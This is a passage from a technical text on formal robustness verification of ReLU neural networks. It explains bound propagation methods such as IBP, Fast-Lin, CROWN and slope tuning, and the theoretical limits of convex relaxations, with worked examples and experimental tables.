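Linear bounds can also be propagated from the input to the output. Marzari and colleagues describe a forward variant that expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, then combines them to get the next layer's bounds. It keeps track of shared inputs, so x1 would still cancel in the worked network. With only one hidden layer, the two directions give the same bound.

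They can differ in deeper networks, because the forward variant has to choose lines before it knows how later layers will use a neuron. Suppose that two neurons in a second hidden layer have the pre-activations h1 + 3 and h1 + 1, where h1 is the undecided neuron from the worked network. Both are active, and the difference between their outputs is always 2. Back-substitution finds this exactly, since the coefficients of h1 add up to 1 − 1 = 0 and no line is needed. The forward variant has already replaced h1 by its lower line in the lower bound for the first neuron, and by its upper line in the upper bound for the second. The difference between these bounds is

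(αz1 + 3) − (z1/2 + 2) = (α − 1/2)z1 + 1.

With α = 1/2 this proves only that the difference is at least 1, and with α = 0 or 1 only that it is at least 0, which is also the IBP bound. DeepZ also works forwards but avoids this loss, because both copies of h1 contain the same additional variable e, which cancels. However, it has to keep track of one such variable for each undecided neuron.

### What it costs

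For a network with m layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass takes about mn² multiplications, and IBP takes about twice as many. Back-substitution for one margin carries a single vector of coefficients through the same matrices, which takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass. With ten classes there are nine margins, so if IBP supplies the hidden intervals, the whole calculation takes about as many multiplications as eleven forward passes.

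The computation grows much faster if back-substitution also supplies the hidden intervals, as it does in Fast-Lin and CROWN. Every hidden neuron then needs its own backward pass to the input. A neuron in layer k takes about kn² multiplications, so the n neurons of that layer take kn³, and all m layers together take about m²n³/2. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this total equals about 3,600 forward passes. Zhang and colleagues give the same order of growth, m²n³. CROWN needs roughly twice as many multiplications as Fast-Lin because its upper and lower bounds have different coefficients, whereas Fast-Lin's parallel lines let both bounds share one set.

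The forward variant stores a coefficient for every input in each neuron's formulas, so its computation grows with the number of inputs instead. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the computation is roughly that of sending 3,072 vectors through the network. This variant suits small inputs with many neurons to bound. The backward variant is a better fit for bounding a few margins on a large input.

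Wong and Kolter's algorithm requires one pass for every input and another for every undecided neuron. They say this part of their approach scales worst and is completely infeasible for ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. They also note that the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, although it can in an exact search.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN in the experiments of 2018

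The tests of both methods measured the largest radius each could certify. That radius has no simple formula, because the lines depend on the intervals, which change with ε. The programs therefore try a value of ε, raise it if the bound on the margin is positive, lower it if not, and repeat. A positive bound certifies that radius and all smaller ones.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with exact answers on digit classifiers small enough for Reluplex, using randomly chosen rival classes. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.031, while the true average was 0.078. On a three-layer network, the figures were 0.023 and 0.068. Solving linear programs instead, with bounds for each neuron computed the same way, raised the certified radii only to 0.032 and 0.025. Better slopes could not have closed most of the gap, because it came from the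 triangle bound itself.

Linear programs also took far longer than Fast-Lin. For a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, they certified a radius of 0.034 in 20.8 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031 in 0.16 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues then ran CROWN with its adaptive slopes on the same networks and images. The table gives averages for boxes and random rival classes, with times per image on a single processor core. The last column shows the average size of the smallest change an attack found that switched the classification to the rival.

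| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.18 s | 0.17 s | 0.129 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s | 0.130 |
| Colour photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 19.6 s | 36.7 s | 0.024 |
| Colour photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 9.0 s | 16.7 s | 0.022 |

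The gain was larger for deeper networks, and reached 28% on a six-layer network when the rival was the class the network scored lowest. Zhang and colleagues say computation time less than doubled, but their own figures for the four-layer digit network show that it increased by a factor of 2.3 for boxes.

These gains are averages, so they are compatible with the worked network, where Fast-Lin certifies radii up to 2.25 and CROWN's rule only up to 0.5. They are also small compared with the remaining gap between CROWN's radius and the attack's. The attack's average radius was about four times CROWN's for the two-layer network and 13 times CROWN's for the four-layer network. The true radius lies between the two. In the tests with 20 neurons per layer, where exact answers were available, the attacks came within 20% of the true radius, which suggests that loose bounds also caused much of the gap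 in the larger networks.

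## Tightening the slopes and the intermediate bounds

Back-substitution leaves open the lower slope α of each undecided neuron and the method for computing the intermediate bounds, which are the hidden neurons' intervals (l, u). The resulting bound is sound as long as every slope lies between 0 and 1 and every interval contains all the values its neuron can take. Under these conditions, the two choices affect only how tight the bound is and how long it takes to compute.

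### Gradient ascent on the slopes

Back-substitution ends with a linear function g·x + c of the input, and both g and c depend on the slopes. The certified lower bound is therefore a function of the slopes too:

B(α) = g(α)·x₀ + c(α) − ε·Σ|gᵢ(α)|.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, look for the slopes that make B as large as possible. Later papers call their method α-CROWN. It starts from slopes chosen by a simple rule, computes the derivative of B with respect to each slope, and repeats the step

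α ← min(1, max(0, α + η·∂B/∂α)),

where η is the step size. The minimum and maximum are the projection, which moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end. (The formula in *Fast and Complete* minimises over the slopes where it should maximise. LeCates and Wu print it correctly.)

In the worked network, B = 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. The gradient ascent steps below use η = 0.2 and take the derivative of |t| at t = 0 to be 0.

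| Step | α1 and α2 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The second step certifies class A, and a verifier can stop there because every row is a valid bound. If it continues, the slopes alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 and never reach the best value of 0.5. Smaller steps would get closer, which is why LeCates and Wu reduce the step size after each iteration.

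The projection matters because gradient ascent can push a slope out of the valid range. Suppose that z lies in [−1, 3] and the output is f = h − 1.2z + 0.5. The claim f > 0 is false, because f = −0.1 at z = 3. If we replace h by αz, the resulting bound rises with α until α = 1.2, where it equals 0.5 and would wrongly verify the claim. This bound is invalid because the line 1.2z lies above the ReLU for positive z. The projection stops the slope at 1, where the bound is −0.1, the true minimum of f.

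With one hidden layer, B is the minimum of functions that are linear in the slopes, so any local maximum is also global. In deeper networks, the slopes of different layers multiply one another, and Xu and colleagues note that gradient steps may miss the best values.

### Separate slopes for separate claims

The best slope α for a neuron can depend on which output is being bounded. For a neuron with z in [−1, 3], the output h − 0.1z gets its exact lower bound of 0 at α = 0.1, as shown earlier, while h − 0.9z needs α = 0.9 to get its exact lower bound, also 0. Using α = 0.1 for both lowers the second bound to −2.4, and using α = 0.9 for both lowers the first to −0.8. A verifier that must show a positive margin over nine rival classes should therefore tune a separate set of slopes for each class, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

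The same holds for the backward passes that compute hidden intervals. LeCates and Wu's program Luna keeps one set of slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts.

### Linear programs and the gains from tuning

For fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program with the full triangles, as the dual calculation showed. Xu and colleagues report that their gradient method is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

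Their method can also give a tighter bound than that program. The triangles depend on the intervals, and intervals computed by back-substitution depend on slopes. Gradient ascent can tune all of these slopes together. A linear program has to take the intervals as given, because making l and u variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 steps, the linear program's bound is much tighter than the untuned bound, but the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than both. A new linear program built on the tuned intervals is only slightly tighter than the tuned bound.

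They measured how this affected the running time of a complete verifier, which splits undecided neurons into cases and computes a bound for each case. The claims were about robustly trained networks that classify small colour photographs and have 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. The verifier ran on one processor core and one graphics card for at most an hour per claim. It took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and at most 10 for each later case, stopping early once a bound became positive or no longer improved. The table gives the average seconds per claim.

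| Claims | Linear programs | Fixed slopes, many cases at once | Tuned slopes, one case at a time | Tuned slopes, many cases at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Parallel hardware gave an advantage over linear programs only when the slopes were tuned, because with fixed slopes the bounds were so loose that the verifier had to check too many cases. The gains on the wide and deep networks are probably larger than the table shows, since the version with linear programs ran out of time on about half of those claims and the time limit caps its average.

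### Where the intermediate bounds come from

IBP finds every hidden interval in about two forward passes. Back-substitution can also compute these intervals by starting from each hidden neuron, but this takes far more computation, as estimated earlier. Optimisation-based bound tightening solves two problems per neuron, minimising and maximising its pre-activation. These are usually linear programs, each containing the triangle constraints from all earlier layers. Tsay points out that the method accounts for dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores, but often scales poorly with network size.

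CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that uses IBP for all hidden intervals and back-substitution only for the margins, which keeps the computation close to that of a few forward passes. With one hidden layer, its bounds are as tight as those from back-substitution throughout, because IBP's intervals are exact for that layer.

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes all of these variants of bound propagation by a schedule with one number per layer. The number says how many layers to substitute back before taking the minimum over a stored box:

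- Zero at every layer gives IBP.
- Zero everywhere except at the last layer, which goes all the way to the input, gives the hybrid.
- Going all the way to the input from every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN.

Values in between limit the length of each backward pass. After each pass, Tang's algorithm intersects the new interval with the one from IBP.

That precaution is necessary in the example with two hidden layers from Marzari and colleagues. IBP gives q1 = 4·r1 − 2·r2 the interval [−36, 28]. CROWN's rule gives both first-layer neurons the slope 1, and back-substitution then yields about [−40, 38.7], which is wider than the IBP interval at both ends. With the best slopes, back-substitution yields [−36, 24.5]. The exact range is [−36, 22].

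Many backward passes are unnecessary. Luna runs IBP first and skips back-substitution for the first hidden layer, where the intervals are already exact, and for every neuron that IBP has settled. Skipping the settled neurons is harmless because back-substitution replaces each one by an exact formula and never uses its interval. LeCates and Wu give a different reason, that IBP's interval for a settled neuron is as tight as CROWN's would be. The ten-layer example contradicts this, since back-substitution gives its active neurons much narrower intervals than IBP does.

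### The margin as a hidden neuron

To see how much an interval can matter, let the worked network's margin m be the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer, with output h5 = max(0, m). Add a second neuron in that layer with output h6 = max(0, h1 + h2), and let the network's output be

f = h6 − h5 + 1.6.

Since h1 and h2 are never negative, h6 = h1 + h2. The margin m is always at least 0.5, so h5 = m = h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5. In f, h1 and h2 cancel, which leaves f = x1 + 1.1, with a true minimum of 0.1.

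The neuron h5 has a negative coefficient, so if it is undecided, its upper line replaces it. IBP's interval of [−0.5, 5.5] gives that line the slope 5.5/6, or about 0.917, and

f ≥ (h1 + h2)/12 + (11/12)x1 + 0.683,

with the constant rounded. The terms h1 and h2 no longer cancel completely. The best lower slope for both is 0, and the minimum is then −0.23. The table compares this with other sources for the interval, in each case with the best slopes for the last backward pass.

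| Source of the interval for m | Interval | State of the neuron | Slope of the upper line | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.5, 5.5] | undecided | 0.917 | −0.23 |
| Back-substitution, both slopes 0 or both 1 | [−0.5, 2.5] | undecided | 0.833 | −0.07 |
| Back-substitution, slopes 1/2 | [0.5, 2.5] | active | exact, h5 = m | 0.1 |
| Two linear programs | [0.5, 2.5] | active | exact, h5 = m | 0.1 |
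| Exact search | [0.5, 1.5] | active | exact, h5 = m | 0.1 |

The upper bound of 2.5 is still too high by 1, but this does not affect the bound on f once the neuron is active. An exact search would therefore not tighten the bound on f.

The example also shows how joint tuning can give a tighter bound than a linear program. If the interval for m stays at [−0.5, 2.5], a linear program for f returns −0.07, and no slopes in the last backward pass can improve on that. Lowering the slopes in the pass for m from 1 to 0.8 raises the lower end of that interval to −0.1. This lowers the upper line for h5 and raises the bound on f to 0.06, which already proves that f is positive. At this point the pass for f still works best with slopes of 0 for h1 and h2, while the pass for m works best with slopes of 1/2, so no shared set of slopes is best for both.

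### How errors compound through the layers

Loose intervals leave some neurons undecided unnecessarily. They also raise the upper lines, which makes the next layer's intervals and lines looser. In Marzari and colleagues' example, where the output is f = −2·max(0, q1) + max(0, q2), tightening the interval for q1 helps more than tuning the slope in the last pass.

| Interval for q1 | Lower bound on f, slope 0 for r2 | Lower bound on f, best slope for r2 |
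|---|---|---|
| IBP, [−36, 28] | −42.0 | −40.7 |
| Back-substitution with tuned slopes, [−36, 24.5] | −37.8 | −36.8 |
| Exact, [−36, 22] | −34.6 | −33.6 |

The true minimum is −33. Tuning only the last slope tightens the bound by 1.3, while replacing IBP's interval with the tuned one tightens it by about 4. This network has only two hidden layers. In a deeper one, the narrower interval would also help tighten the bounds for every later layer.

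With the best slopes, a narrower interval can never make the output bound worse, because each new triangle lies inside the old one. CROWN's fixed rule doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example with [−4, 3] and [−1, 3] showed. During tuning, the slopes are not yet the best ones, and LeCates and Wu found that gradient steps aimed only at improving the output bound can widen hidden intervals. Luna therefore keeps the tightest interval found so far for each neuron. When a step produces a wider interval, Luna uses the old one for the bound but computes the gradient as if it had used the new one. Otherwise the slopes that produced the wider interval would get a gradient of zero, and tuning could not correct them.

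Tighter intervals also reduce the work of an exact search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each ReLU they settle as active or inactive halves the worst-case number of cases. The solver in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) also stores the multipliers from the dual program that prove each such neuron's state.

### Tools and methods from 2025 and 2026

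LeCates and Wu compared Luna, which they wrote in C++, with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind the top two verifiers in VNN-COMP 2024 and 2025. Both programs took 20 gradient steps on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 competition. On CPUs with 40 cores, Luna's average output intervals were narrower on five benchmarks, equally wide on four and slightly wider on two. The largest difference was about 10%, on networks that approximate controllers. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within the 300-second limit, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a GPU, both finished all of them. The table gives average seconds per instance.

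| Benchmark | Luna, processor | auto_LiRPA, processor | Luna, graphics card | auto_LiRPA, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks that encode logic problems | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Lattice networks, up to 67 million parameters | 18.6 | 45.0 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Colour photographs, 100 classes | 44.9 | 136.6 | 13.3 | 25.4 |

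Much of Luna's advantage on small networks comes from starting up faster. In a separate test on a tiny network, Luna needed about 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, a difference that accounts for nearly all of the CPU gap in the first two rows. The GPU slowed both programs on the small networks and helped only on the large ones. The comparison covers interval widths and running times but not how many claims each program proved, so it doesn't show whether the narrower intervals changed any verdicts.

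Other recent work extends slope tuning beyond ReLUs. For an activation function such as GELU, which is common in language models, no simple range of slopes guarantees a valid line through the origin. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) allows any slope and shifts the line up or down until it is valid. For a lower line with slope α, the shift is the smallest value of the activation minus αz over [l, u]. For a ReLU, the shift is zero for every slope from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with α = 1.2 and u = 3, it is −0.6, which changes the false bound of 0.5 to the correct −0.1. Kern and colleagues report that their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the same kind of shift for functions of several variables,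 to tune slopes jointly for a neural controller and the physical system it steers.

For regions defined by straight-line distance, the shift can also take advantage of the region's shape. Suppose that two neurons have the pre-activations x1 and x2, the point (x1, x2) lies within distance 1 of the origin, and the output is −h1 − h2. The box around this disc gives each neuron the interval [−1, 1], and the upper lines give

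−h1 − h2 ≥ −(x1 + x2)/2 − 1.

The difference between −h1 − h2 and −(x1 + x2)/2 is −(|x1| + |x2|)/2, which never falls below −0.71 on the disc. The constant can therefore rise from −1 to −0.71, a factor of √2 improvement. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) computes such constants for whole layers and proves that, for n neurons and a ball centred on zero, the improvement is at most a factor of √n. It derives the linear bound's coefficients from the slopes α, whereas Chiu and colleagues tune the coefficients directly.

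Marzari and colleagues estimate the intermediate bounds by running the network on random inputs from the region and basing each hidden interval on the values they observe. The intervals are much tighter, and the radii their method certifies are up to 3.62 times those of methods that give full proofs. But a sampled interval can be too narrow. If sampling gave [−1.9, 1.9] for z1 in the worked network, the upper line would have height 1.95 at z1 = 2, below the true output of 2. Marzari and colleagues state their guarantees with at least 99% confidence, so a positive result is strong statistical evidence rather than a proof.

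### Which setting to try first

For a network with one hidden layer, no other method can improve IBP's intervals, so it is best to use them and go straight to tuning the slopes. For a deeper network, the hybrid is worth trying first because it takes little time and may be enough if the region is small or training has kept the intervals narrow. If the hybrid fails, the next step is to compute back-substitution intervals for the undecided neurons from the second hidden layer onwards and intersect them with IBP's. The final stage is to tune all the slopes together for about 20 steps, with separate slopes for each margin, and stop at the first positive bound. Tuning only the last backward pass makes sense when memory is short, but the examples here suggest that the hidden intervals often matter more.

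Linear programs for individual neurons are worth trying only on small networks or for a few neurons whose intervals barely cross zero. If the bound stops rising while it is still negative, and an attack finds no counterexample, the remaining options are to split neurons into cases or to bound several neurons jointly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses joint bounds for only a selected few neurons to limit the running time.

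## What bounds on single neurons lose, and how splitting recovers it

With the right slopes, back-substitution finds the worked network's minimum margin of 0.5 exactly. For the maximum it gives 2.5, although the true value is 1.5. Tuning the slopes does not lower this bound, and the intervals [−2, 2] for z1 and z2 are already exact. A solver that used the full triangle bound for both neurons would also return 2.5. At the origin, for example, the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1, although both outputs are 0 there. No method that bounds each neuron separately could therefore prove that the margin always stays below 2, even though it does.

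The loss comes from the way z1 and z2 depend on each other. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2,

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Each upper line replaces |z|/2 by its largest value, which is 1, so the two lines together give

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2.

But the pair (z1, z2) stays inside the diamond described earlier, where |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. The last term of the identity is therefore at most 1, and

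h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this joint inequality gives m ≤ x1 + 1 − x1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the exact maximum. The inequality does not hold on the whole box of intervals. At z1 = z2 = 2, its left side is 4 and its right side is 3, so a method can use it only after ruling out that corner.

### How large the loss is on trained networks

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues computed this limit, the best result that any method with separate bounds for each neuron can reach. For every hidden neuron they solved two linear programs, one for each end of its interval, with triangle bounds on all earlier neurons. They then solved one more for each rival class to bound the margin. No choice of slopes can improve on the result, because the programs already use the best slopes for every interval and for the margin.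 The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's algorithm, PGD attacks, and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit. The table covers networks that classify handwritten digits. The third column gives the share of test images for which the solver found an error inside the region. The last three columns give the share that each method failed to certify.

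| Training and hidden layers | ε | Error found | Mixed-integer solver | Best single-neuron bounds | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 of 100 | 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| PGD, 2 of 100 | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| PGD, 1 of 500 | 0.1 | 14.4% | 30.8% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary, 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 2 of 100 | 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
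| Linear bound, 2 of 100 | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The best single-neuron bounds improve on Wong and Kolter's in every row, but in most rows they remain far from the exact answer. For the network with one hidden layer, the intervals are exact, so the gap comes only from bounding each neuron separately. The solver certified 69% of the images for this network and the best single-neuron bounds only 40%, so for at least 29% of the images the network is robust but separate bounds cannot prove it. The gap is much smaller for the network in the last row, which was trained to minimise a certified bound.

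Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the radii at which PGD found a counterexample. For digit networks with ordinary or PGD training, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The ratio was below 1.5 for digit networks trained with the linear bound, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the colour-photograph networks. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because it used only ten images from each data set, and because the true radius may lie well below the one PGD found.

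They also proved that one natural alternative to relaxing the ReLUs first has the same limit. It keeps the exact equations h = max(0, z), attaches a multiplier to each, and searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound. That bound equals the one from the triangles.

### Functions that interval bounds cannot prove exactly

Many different networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Several theorems establish when choosing a different network for the function can avoid the loss.

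The first example concerns IBP on a task with one input. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class, so the natural boundaries are at −1 and 1. The function 1 − |x| is positive between these boundaries and negative outside them. A ReLU network can compute it as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but over [−r, r] IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the true minimum is 1 − r. IBP therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below 0.5, although the classification is correct for all radii below 1.

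*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves that no ReLU network of any size lets IBP certify all three points for every radius below 1. The proof uses a general theorem that if a network outputs y at two inputs, then IBP's output range for some interval strictly between them contains y. A network that classified the three points correctly at every radius below 1 would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would output 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, IBP's range for some interval inside (−1, 1) would then contain 0. That interval fits inside [−r, r] for some r below 1, so IBP's range for [−r, r] would also contain 0, and IBP could not certify it.

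The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and each must be certified within a radius α of at most 1. The same paper proves that IBP cannot certify every point for any one-hidden-layer network if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. Yet a network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of such points by adding up one tent-shaped function for each point.

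The revised version of *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) summarises its main theorem as saying that interval analysis cannot be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. That wording is too broad, because the ReLU is not invertible (it sends every negative number to 0), yet IBP bounds it exactly. The limit applies to functions that leave a value and later return to it, as 1 − |x| does with the value 0.

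These results don't mean that IBP must do badly on a trained network. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, however small, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. For the three points, some network therefore lets IBP certify a radius of 0.99. The impossibility theorem rules out only a single network that works for all radii up to the boundary. The 2021 paper offers its results as an explanation for the gap between a certified accuracy of about 60% on small colour photographs and an ordinary accuracy above 95%. A loss of precision that can be made arbitrarily small can't explain this gap by itself, although the earlier theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable network is small or that training will find it.

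### Functions that the triangle bound cannot prove exactly

For functions of one input, tighter bounds help. Baader and colleagues work with functions made of finitely many straight pieces and require exact output bounds on every interval. Under IBP, some network achieves this for every function that only rises or only falls. The building block is a ramp from 0 up to a height b, which a network can compute as

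b − max(0, b − max(0, s)),

where s is a rising linear function of the input. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one everything above b, so IBP gets both ends right. The triangle bound also covers convex functions, as the earlier result on fixed slopes implies. Bounding all neurons of one layer jointly is exact for suitable networks that compute any function of this kind.

With two inputs, the triangle bound fails on a very simple function, the larger of x and y. A network can compute it as y + max(0, x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the pre-activation x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the upper line gives

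max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The function increases in both inputs, so evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners of the box gives its true range without any relaxation.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so near some point of the line x = y, every neuron either keeps the same state or switches exactly on that line. They show that on a small enough box around that point, one can replace the whole network with a linear function plus a single multiple of max(0, x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. The only function of this form that computes the right values is y + max(0, x − y), and its bound is too high.

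This theorem also concerns exactness on every box. In the network above, the excess on a square with sides of length w is w/2, so it vanishes as the square shrinks. Verification only requires the bound to be on the right side of zero for the regions in question, so an error smaller than the true margin is tolerable. These theorems do not determine how large the errors are in a particular trained network, which is an empirical question that Salman and colleagues' experiments address.

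### Tighter bounds that use a neuron's own inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its pre-activation z, not to the separate inputs that make up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of those inputs and the neuron's output when the inputs range over a box. This relaxation still treats one neuron at a time, but it can be much tighter than the triangle.

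Let the neuron compute z = Σwⱼxⱼ + b. For each input, let pⱼ be the end of its interval that makes z smaller and qⱼ the end that makes z larger. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z with the inputs in I at pⱼ and all others at qⱼ. Adding inputs to I can only lower ℓ(I). Whenever ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and one further input k would make it negative, the output satisfies

h ≤ Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − pⱼ) + ℓ(I)·(xₖ − pₖ)/(qₖ − pₖ),

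where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, these inequalities describe the set completely.

For z1 = x1 + x2 on the square, both inputs at their upper ends give z1 = 2, and lowering either one to −1 gives 0. Lowering the other as well gives −2. The formula therefore produces two upper bounds,

h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1.

The average of these two bounds is the usual upper line, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, so using both is at least as tight everywhere. At the corner (1, −1), the smaller one is 0, which is correct, while the usual line gives 1. For z2 = x1 − x2, the two bounds are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

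In the network for the larger of two numbers, the same formula gives max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding y to both sides shows that the output is at most 1, which is the exact bound. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through this case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* and extend it to the largest of any number of inputs by comparing the largest value so far with one new input at a time.

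With the new bounds, the upper bound on the worked network's margin becomes 2.5 − max(|x1|, |x2|). This is exact along the edges of the square but is still 2.5 at the origin. The bounds for h1 and h2 each allow the value 1 there, and they do not constrain the two neurons jointly.

A neuron with d inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but a verifier can find the tightest one at a given point without listing them all if it sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from pⱼ towards qⱼ. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers that use this method. FastC2V runs back-substitution once, finds the point where the bound is worst, replaces upper lines with inequalities that are tighter at that point, and runs back-substitution again. OptC2V adds the inequalities to a linear program in three rounds. The table shows the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 test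 images, excluding those the network misclassified, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Method | Digits, 6 × 100 | Digits, 9 × 200 | Digits, large convolutional | Colour photographs, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
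| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| No counterexample found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On six of the seven networks in the full comparison, FastC2V certified more images than the linear program with triangles, in much less time. One well-chosen upper line for each neuron can thus certify more images than all three sides of the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the plain linear program, but their figures for the large convolutional network give a factor of about 4. The last row counts images on which an attack failed. On the two fully connected networks, which had no robust training, this count is much higher than the number of images any method certified.

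### Joint bounds on several neurons

The kPoly method in the table instead bounds small groups of neurons jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues developed it in 2019 from a relaxation called k-ReLU. As Mao and colleagues describe it, k-ReLU takes up to k undecided neurons in one layer and searches for linear inequalities that connect all their pre-activations and outputs. If z1 and z2 are in one group, one such inequality is h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

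Grouping helps only if the method uses more information about the pre-activations than their separate intervals. Salman and colleagues prove that, over a plain box, the separate triangles already give the smallest convex set for a whole layer of ReLUs. In the worked network, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 must also both lie in [−2, 2], which cuts the box down to the diamond. The inequality then needs checking only at the diamond's four corners, because h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 is convex and so is largest at a corner. This difference equals 1 at all four corners.

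The difficulty is the number of possible groups. A layer with 100 undecided neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a larger group needs more inequalities. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore selects only a few neurons.

Even unlimited groups leave a gap in networks with more than one hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove this for the tightest possible relaxation that handles each layer as a whole. In their example, x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and the first hidden layer has the outputs

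u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The corner (−1, −1) of the square gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and the corner (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0, so no relaxation of this kind can give a lower bound above 0. The true minimum is 1. If u1 or u2 is zero, its term in f is already 1. If both are positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 1. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

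Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the entire network. If we separate the two halves of the example with enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, no group of layers relaxed together spans both halves. Mao and colleagues show that the problem then remains for any method that relaxes a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, as long as the fraction is below one.

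They also prove that for every ReLU network and input region, some other network computes the same function there and has exact bounds under their layer-by-layer relaxation. The proof adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building the new network requires knowing that range in advance. The result therefore shows what such networks can express but doesn't provide a way to verify them.

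### Branch and bound

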